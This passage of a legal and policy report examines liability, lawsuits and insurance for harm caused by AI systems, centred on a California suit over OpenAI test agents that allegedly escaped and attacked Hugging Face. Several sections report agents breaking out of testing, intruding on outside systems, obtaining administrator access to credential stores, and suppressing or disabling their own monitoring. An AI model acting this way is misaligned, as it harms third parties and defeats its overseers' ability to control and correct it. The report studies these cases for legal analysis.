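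Plaintiffs can prove a design defect more easily in California than in most states. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. A developer that cannot explain its own model might find this difficult. California also lets bystanders sue over defective products, so the victim need not have bought or used the agent.

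The economic loss rule applies here too, because strict product liability normally covers only injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. The businesses at the port could not use it to recover their $30 million.

### What the chatbot cases have settled

The nearest precedents are lawsuits over chatbots. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had talked for months with characters on the company's Character.AI app, and she alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on it.

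On May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also let claims continue against Google, which Garcia said had supplied technology used in the app.

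The ruling established only that Garcia's claims could proceed. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to reject.

OpenAI faces many more suits, and Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the number of private ones in the dozens. The best known came in August 2025 from the parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. In other cases, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT worsened delusions, gave dangerous medical advice or contributed to killings. In one case and several like it, plaintiffs used California's Unfair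 Competition Law to argue that ChatGPT in effect practices psychotherapy without a license. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described the theories in these cases as untested.

States have also sued. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's June complaint names Altman personally, has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. In August, AInauten's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reported that the case was before federal judge Aileen Cannon and that OpenAI was trying to keep it away from a state jury.

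On October 14, eight more states, seven of them with Republican attorneys general, filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits as coordinated, with large identical passages. The complaints mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on users, but they also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

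Some of this would help a victim of an AI agent, who can cite Conway's ruling to argue that the agent is a product and that the company that supplied the underlying model is a proper defendant. Causation should be easier to prove than in a suit over a suicide or a shooting, where the developer can blame a person's own decision. There is no such decision to blame when an agent breaks into a computer uninstructed. The misuse defense OpenAI raised against the Raines should be weaker for the same reason. A free-speech defense would also be weak, because deleting someone's booking is an action rather than an opinion.

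Other parts of the chatbot suits apply poorly to harm from AI agents. The chatbot plaintiffs allege deaths and injuries, so the economic loss rule rarely bars their claims. Most were also users or users' families, and argue that OpenAI should have warned them, but a developer cannot usefully warn a stranger whose server its agent will later attack. The suits over killings are closer to agent cases because some of the victims never used ChatGPT, although a person did the killing in those cases.

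### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit avoids many of these difficulties because the state does not have to prove it suffered a loss. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The title lists the remedies he seeks, which do not include damages to compensate victims.

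Bonta's main factual claim is that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them in experiments, and that it told the public these tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. He also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which Bonta presents as evidence of poor monitoring. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for.

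The complaint also covers other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the places the agents reached, including Australian government websites and RubyGems, a library of code that many programmers use. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Others obtained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys.

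OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court. Several of the most damaging ones come from its own admissions, so it will have trouble disputing that those incidents happened. The argument is more likely to be about what they mean in law.

### The two legal theories

Bonta's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" is broader here than in criminal law. The state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive or that a particular customer believed them. OpenAI could argue that its statements about safety were too general to mislead anyone. That argument may not persuade a court if OpenAI promised constant oversight and then learned from the victim about an attack that had lasted two and a half days.

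The other claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the use of a river or road. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens everyone who relies on connected computers. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state fears agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions.

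Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let environmental groups pursue a nuisance claim against ExxonMobil over single-use plastics.

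Bonta has one advantage over the lawyers in those cases, because he is complaining about what OpenAI did on its own premises. That is closer to the old nuisance cases about factory smoke than to a complaint about selling paint. His difficulty is that most of the harm to the public has not happened yet, and OpenAI will also say that it has fixed the problem. Bonta can answer that claim with OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

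### What the state wants

Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. This kind of restitution returns what a company took from people, so it would more likely go to misled customers than to Hugging Face.

Each defendant faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what the judge counts as a violation. The number of misled users below is invented, and the other numbers come from the complaint.

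| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control in testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in that attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each user misled about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

The judge may set a lower amount per violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The total was that large because the trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation. The deception claim could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the break-in. The penalties would go to the government.

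### OpenAI's response and the next steps

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company takes misalignment seriously and had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI engaged constructively. He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

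A defendant in California ordinarily has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response was not yet due in early December. OpenAI will probably file a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a claim because it fails even if every alleged fact is true. It could also try to move the case to federal court, but both claims rest on state law, and when ExxonMobil did this with Bonta's plastics suit, a federal judge sent the case back to state court. If the case survives, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and that evidence may matter more to other plaintiffs than the verdict. A judge would decide the case without a jury, since California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to one under the Unfair Competition Law.

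A win on deception alone would establish that a developer has to pay if it misdescribes how it tests its models, but not that the tests were unlawful. A developer could protect itself by promising less. A win on nuisance would be much more important, because it would mean that a state can use a 19th-century law to control how a company tests AI, without waiting for a disaster or for Congress to act. Either way, a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, so the law would change only if an appeals court agreed.

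If the judge dismisses the nuisance claim, negligence and product liability would remain open, because Bonta has not raised them. Hugging Face could still sue for its own losses. A settlement would bind only OpenAI and, like the *Garcia* settlement, would leave the legal questions unresolved.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states pressing OpenAI over the break-in, and Axios reports that more than a dozen attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents.

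### Private suits to prevent harm

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups filed a more ambitious suit in the same court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies know of no reliable way to control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

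The nonprofits will first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property, a requirement that does not apply to the attorney general. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time and other resources to respond to a threat to its mission, so the nonprofits may be able to sue if they can document that they did so.

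A person who only fears harm from AI has a harder time suing, especially in federal court. In September 2025, a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a safety advocate's suit to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until it adopted safety measures. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the judge found that he lacked standing, the personal stake that federal courts require, but let him revise most of his claims. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also doubt that a lawsuit can stop a catastrophe before it happens.

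## Whether the threat of damages would change what developers do

Liability can lead developers to take more precautions even if few cases reach a verdict, as long as they expect carelessness to cost them more than the precautions would. Whether they expect this depends on whether victims would sue and win, which is uncertain for harm from AI agents, and on whether the developer could pay the damages.

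### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Since a company cannot lose more than its assets A, an accident that has a probability p each year and would cause harm H can cost it, on average, at most

p × (H or A, whichever is smaller).

If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company expects to pay at most $100 million. The table gives the same calculation for accidents of other sizes, with the company and probability unchanged.

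| Harm from the accident | Expected harm per year | Most the company expects to pay | Share it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 million | 1% |

The company would therefore turn down any precaution against the trillion-dollar accident that cost more than $100 million a year.

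Liability alone gives a developer even less incentive to limit the damage from a catastrophe than to prevent one. Suppose a faster way of shutting agents down would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion. That would be worth $800 million a year to the public but nothing to the company, which would lose everything in either case. Halving the chance of the accident instead would save the company $50 million a year.

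But the possibility of bankruptcy also makes care slightly cheaper, because if the company went bankrupt, its victims would have taken the money it spent on care anyway. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that this matters little when accidents are unlikely. In this example, it lowers the cost of a precaution by 0.1%.

Trout also asked which developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most insurance he thinks any company can buy. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed new money from investors who might have refused. His figures date from 2025 and are too low for Anthropic, which now has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could pay $20 billion in cash, and in the trillion-dollar case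 it would be in much the same position as the company in the table. But it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, and if it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

A company can also keep few assets to limit what it could be made to pay. In a 1990 study, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. A shell company could run agents on a frontier model even though it could not afford to train one.

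Competition can weaken the incentive to take care even when the developer could pay damages in full. Suppose another month of testing would cut expected damages by $20 million, but a rival would take $300 million in sales during the delay. The developer would release the model now. Most of that $300 million would move from one company to another, so the public would lose much less from the delay than the developer would. Trout considers this race for market share one of the main reasons AI companies may take too little care. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over improving AI. A company that believes this would need to expect very large damages before it slowed down.

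### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on inability to pay comes from Texas oil and gas wells. In "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow" (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a rule that made producers post a bond or similar guarantee against environmental damage. Texas introduced the rule in stages, so he could compare producers already covered by it with those not yet covered. About 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most of them were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% didn't change theirs. Environmental damage, including to groundwater, fell sharply.

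Before the Texas rule, small producers could cause damage and then go bankrupt, so liability did little to restrain them. A similar requirement for AI would probably affect startups and small deployers most. It's less clear that such a requirement would work for catastrophes, because Texas had long experience of leaking wells and nobody has comparable records for AI.

Studies of accident rates give mixed results. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) compared traffic deaths across US states from 1970 to 1998, when some of them adopted "no-fault" laws that limit crash victims' right to sue. They estimated that the reduced liability raised deaths by about 6%. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, since they can die in them, but liability still seems to have made them more careful. An AI developer is in no physical danger from its agents, so liability might matter more to it.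 But liability may also work better on drivers, because car crashes are common and drivers know roughly what the law expects of them.

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) found almost the opposite for other kinds of accidents. They examined state laws from 1981 to 2000 that made it harder to sue or reduced what victims could collect, and associated those laws with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths overall. One explanation they offered is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them. The same could be true of an AI model that helps companies find security flaws. But states that restrict lawsuits, like states that adopt no-fault laws, may differ from other states in ways these studies did not capture.

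Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) made a cleaner comparison, using a 1994 federal law that ended most manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. They found that planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, and that their owners and pilots took more care. This is good evidence for keeping AI deployers and users responsible. It is less useful for judging harm to strangers, because a pilot can check the plane before takeoff, whereas Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI was running a test.

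A study by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) bears on opponents' fear that liability would stop companies from developing better products. It compared American manufacturers' liability costs in the early 1980s with their research spending and the new products they introduced. Low and moderate liability costs went with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which Viscusi and Moore thought fit the growing number of lawsuits over defective designs. They did not measure whether the new products were safer. Most AI research makes models more capable, so a 15% increase in research would be welcome only if much of it went into safety.

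Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied a sudden rise in liability costs for suppliers of materials used in medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants containing Teflon began to fail. The small company that made them went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. After this and a wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Patenting of the materials did not change significantly.

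DuPont was in a similar position to an AI developer whose model is a small part of another company's medical product. If a hospital software company could not pay the people it harmed, they would sue the developer, which might then stop selling to hospitals. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, while selling models to other businesses is a large part of AI developers' business, so they have more reason to keep selling and make the product safer. The comparison fits better for developers that give their models away.

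In most of these studies, the injured people had bought or used the product. Trout expects liability to make less difference in such cases, because customers who hear about injuries stop buying. People who aren't customers can't put that pressure on a company. As an example of a catastrophe that would harm such people, Trout in December 2025 described a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something like this seven months later, though with much less damage. The studies may therefore understate how much liability could do to prevent harmful acts that AI systems take without instruction, as long as the victims can win their cases.

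### How insurance changes the incentive

Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to tort victims. In practice, then, the threat many companies face from damages is a higher premium.

Suppose a startup with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the startup's own expected loss is only $10 million because it can't lose more than its assets. A monitoring system that costs $40 million a year would halve the risk. Without insurance, the startup wouldn't buy the system, which would save it only $5 million a year. If the law required $20 billion of cover and an insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the annual premium would be $200 million without monitoring and $100 million with it. The startup would then buy the system and save $60 million a year after paying for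 it. It wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because it would be paying $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million.

The result depends on the insurer noticing the monitoring system and reducing the premium. If the insurer charged $200 million regardless, the startup would save nothing by being careful and would have even less incentive to do so than it had without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard, and Cohen and Dehejia found signs of it in car insurance, where wider coverage led to more traffic deaths. Insurers try to prevent it by making customers pay the first part of each loss, inspecting the business, and refusing claims from customers who broke the policy's conditions.

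Insurers sometimes help reduce risk. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes. But Abraham, who co-wrote *Untangling AI Liability*, and Daniel Schwarcz have documented the limits of relying on insurers to do this. According to Trout's summary of the critics' evidence, insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-checking or hiding information. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund his research. He thinks the market will not cover AI catastrophes well unless the government intervenes.

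### The AI exclusions of 2026

Most general business policies used not to mention AI, so insurers could have to pay for accidents they had not priced. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes the standard forms that many insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI. One applies to a business's whole general liability policy and, according to the law firm Fenwick, excludes such claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. Another, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes only those for personal or advertising injury, which includes defamation.

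Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition would almost certainly cover an agent built on a language model. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* says commercial insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" exclusions for generative AI. Some have sought wider exclusions, including WR Berkley, which proposed excluding any claim that results from the use of AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

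Insurers worry that many customers will have the same accident at once. Consider an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 10 claims and will very rarely get more than 20, so $20 million is nearly always enough. If all the customers instead use the same model and one flaw affects them all at once, there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims, or $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but the second insurer needs 50 times as much in reserve. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told reporters that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims.

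The exclusions could make businesses more careful or less. A retailer with plenty of money has to pay for its agent's accidents itself, so it has more reason to supervise the agent. A small firm may go bankrupt, which leaves the victim with nothing unless the developer is also liable. General liability policies would not have covered many AI losses anyway, since they mostly exclude financial losses that do not result from an injury or damaged property.

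### Policies that cover AI agents

Other insurers now sell the cover that the exclusions remove. In November 2026, the American insurer Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authorized scope, acts without a required approval or fails to stay within established controls. These conditions describe an uninstructed act well. The policy may cover both the business's own losses and claims by outsiders, including those for injury or property damage caused by an agent's online actions.

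In return, Cowbell asks how the business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have, and what controls govern their use. A firm that lets an agent make payments without approval would presumably pay more or get no policy. One of Cowbell's examples is an agent that pays canceled orders and pays other orders twice, with no employee signing off. People who want to limit developers' liability expect deployers to provide the kind of supervision Cowbell asks about, and an insurer can ask for it before any accident.

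Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a more intrusive approach by Harbor, a San Francisco startup that wants to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. In December, the London company Redberry launched a policy with premiums based on the risk of each deployment, according to Business Quarter's *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents* (2026).

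All three insurers sell mainly to businesses that use agents. An insurer can require its customers to add an approval step, but it has little influence over how OpenAI trains a model. If enough insurers charged more to cover agents built on one developer's models, that developer would lose sales. None of the three has publicly reported setting prices this way.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about their own cover

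People familiar with OpenAI's insurance policy told the Financial Times that the company had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Another person said the figure was much lower. Dey (2025), summarizing the report for Reuters, writes that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and creating a "captive", an insurer owned by the business it insures. Anthropic was using some of its own funds for possible settlements. Kalinich said insurers lacked enough capacity to cover companies that provide models.

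A captive insurer, which is owned by the company it insures, helps that company save for losses, but it brings in no outside money and no outsider with a reason to inspect the company. Trout would therefore forbid developers from meeting an insurance requirement through a captive they own alone.

In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning is hard to dismiss, even though companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable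 danger in a prospectus because investors can sue over one they left out. Trout puts the reserves of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so the trillion-dollar accident in the first table would use up nearly all of them.

The filing also describes smaller risks. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied, and that the company has promised some indemnities with no upper limit. Because Anthropic must pay part of its losses itself, liability should still influence its decisions about ordinary accidents. However, the settlement, which EconoFact calls the largest copyright settlement in history, is only about 1% of the money Anthropic now has on hand.

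### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s. Insurers would not fully cover a reactor accident, and companies did not want to build reactors without a limit on what they could owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed both concerns, and it now works in three steps:

- The operator of a large reactor must buy private liability insurance, currently $500 million per site, from a pool of insurers.
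- If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million for each reactor it owns. With about 95 reactors, the total comes to roughly $16 billion.
- The operators owe nothing beyond that total, and Congress decides whether to give victims more.

The limit was much lower at first, at $560 million from 1959 to 1982, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020). *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a similar structure in European countries that follow the Paris Convention, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

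The main proposal to adapt this model is Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). In his later paper, Trout suggests requiring the few major developers to insure only against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer they jointly own. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

Shared payments give companies a reason to watch one another. If five developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion to any one developer's accident, all of them would care whether OpenAI's test agents could reach the internet. Nuclear operators watch one another through an institute they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It inspects its members' plants, and its ratings affect what operators pay for some of their insurance.

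Critics call the cap a subsidy, because the industry runs a risk that it does not pay for. In the trillion-dollar example, a $16 billion cap would reduce the company's maximum expected payment from $100 million a year to $16 million, so it would weaken the company's incentive more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. The size of the nuclear subsidy is uncertain. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor after Congress raised the cap in 1988, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates depend on how likely a very large accident is, which is even less certain for AI.

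Trout has also proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge for the risk. In the same example, $900 billion of the harm is more than the company could pay, so the government would charge it 1/1,000 of that, or $900 million a year. With the $100 million it already expects to pay, the company would bear the full $1 billion. But if officials underestimated the chance of the harm as 1 in 10,000, they would charge only $90 million. Weil's punitive damages would also be too low if the risk were underestimated.

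Defining the accident would be harder too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" that the insurance should cover. Investigators can measure a release of radiation, but a group of AI agents might cause harm through thousands of small intrusions that look like ordinary crime.

The nuclear model also does not support relying on liability alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors, so Congress could cap damages without giving up its main means of preventing accidents. If the administration capped AI developers' liability without creating comparable oversight, developers would have less reason to be careful than they do now.

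### What developers have changed so far

Some developers changed their products after lawsuits in 2025, but mostly to protect young users of chatbots. The table compares those changes with others that had less to do with the courts.

| Change | Date | Legal pressure beforehand | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic agrees to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded | September 2025 | Required by the settlement | None needed |
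| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | The Raine family had sued a month earlier | Publicity, an FTC inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | October 2025 | Garcia and other families had sued | Publicity, regulators' questions and a Senate bill |
| OpenAI isolates its test environments better | August 2026 | California had not yet sued | The break-in itself |
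| Anthropic suspends internet access for internal evaluations | October 2026 | No reported suit over the incidents | The incidents and the embarrassment of disclosing them |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | November 2026 | No reported suit over the model | Its campaign to slow AI development |

The copyright case shows the clearest effect, but it concerned how Anthropic obtained its training data, not whether its models were safe. Character.AI's decision is the best evidence on safety. The company gave up teenage customers for its main product, open-ended chat, while defending suits from several families. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company, so the suits alone may not have been enough. But the suits probably helped create that pressure, since Garcia's case made her son's death national news.

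The last three changes are closer to the administration's concerns, but there is little sign that liability caused them. OpenAI announced its new precautions about three months before California sued. It may have expected a lawsuit, and deterrence is supposed to work before anyone sues, but its agents had just attacked its own research computers, which was reason enough to contain them better. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that Anthropic's delay came while the company was asking for mandatory checks on AI, so the delay is a better example of a developer acting on its own warnings than of one responding to the courts.

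Cutting the test environment's link to the internet would have cost OpenAI little compared with a large judgment, so the company would have had good reason to do it if liability had been a strong deterrent before July. It left the link in place. Its managers may have thought an escape was unlikely, or that nobody would win a lawsuit over one. Any internal messages disclosed in California's case may show which.

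## Whether liability discourages companies from reporting incidents

Some of the most damaging allegations in California's suit come from OpenAI's own admissions, and other developers have probably noticed. Hoefer explains that a candid incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were inadequate. These details help other developers prevent the next failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use them to prove that the company knew about a danger.

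This conflict already affects investigations of ordinary data breaches, where fear of lawsuits can make companies less candid even internally. For "How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity" (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with breaches. They found that lawyers often run the investigation so that the company can keep its findings confidential, and that some tell the investigators not to put conclusions or recommendations in writing. Companies do not always succeed in keeping these findings confidential. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give its security firm's report on a breach to customers who were suing over it.

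### What developers have to report

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its AI agent broke out of a test. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. But all three laws define these incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly qualified. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold.

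Developers have therefore mostly decided for themselves when to report incidents. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked about it. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and then emailed a general government inbox. It later apologized to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. OpenAI did not attribute the delay to fear of lawsuits, but a company with that fear would be unlikely to admit it.

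The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the act covers the attack. The office judged the report insufficient and began investigating. Another developer might respond by reporting its own incidents more fully, or by reporting only what the law plainly requires.

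### The November recommendation and the December memo

On November 12 the Super Intelligence Force met at the White House. Its officials recommended that agencies ease their cyber liability policies so that AI companies would report critical incidents, according to Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*. The task force urged agencies to limit "regulatory liability" for 12 months and possibly longer. An unnamed administration official told Eastland that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

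Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes the meeting differently, relying on a statement from an administration spokesperson. In this account, Emil Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Separately, the members discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers such as banks and energy companies, rather than AI developers, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fearing legal consequences.

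In a memo dated December 7, the White House then told agencies to review their policies on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting" and take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The memo covers threats that companies face, including incidents they have no legal duty to disclose, according to Bloomberg's description as relayed by Stan (2026) in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*. Companies that come forward could get legal protection but would still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report. Clayton called the memo a message to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026).

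The memo therefore seems meant mainly for companies that report attacks on themselves. It may also help some developers, since "other sectors" could include them. The memo covers any person or company that voluntarily reports a vulnerability or incident to repair or prevent damage, according to a Korean summary of Bloomberg's report, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026). A developer whose agent broke into another company could argue that its report qualifies, since the break-in was a cybersecurity incident for the victim.

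| Report | November 12 meeting, per Eastland | November 12 meeting, per Reuters | December 7 memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power company reports an attack on itself | Not the main concern | Protection discussed | Covered |
| A developer reports that its agent broke into another company | Protection recommended | Standards discussed, no protection mentioned | Possibly covered |
| A developer reports that its agent sent the police a false tip | Protection recommended, if the incident is "critical" | Standards discussed, no protection mentioned | Probably not covered |

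Eastland calls the November recommendation a turnaround from October, when the task force threatened developers with unspecified consequences. That is fair if her account of the meeting is accurate, but the memo itself is a smaller change. It does not withdraw the October demand, and punishing companies that hide incidents is consistent with protecting those that report them. The memo is harder to reconcile with Bessent's principle that developers should be liable for what they build. If an agency dropped a case over a break-in because the developer had reported it, the developer would escape a penalty for the break-in.

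### What an agency can promise

An agency can promise to seek a lower penalty from a company that voluntarily reports an incident, or not to use the report in its own enforcement cases. Developers would value such a promise from the FTC, which is already investigating them.

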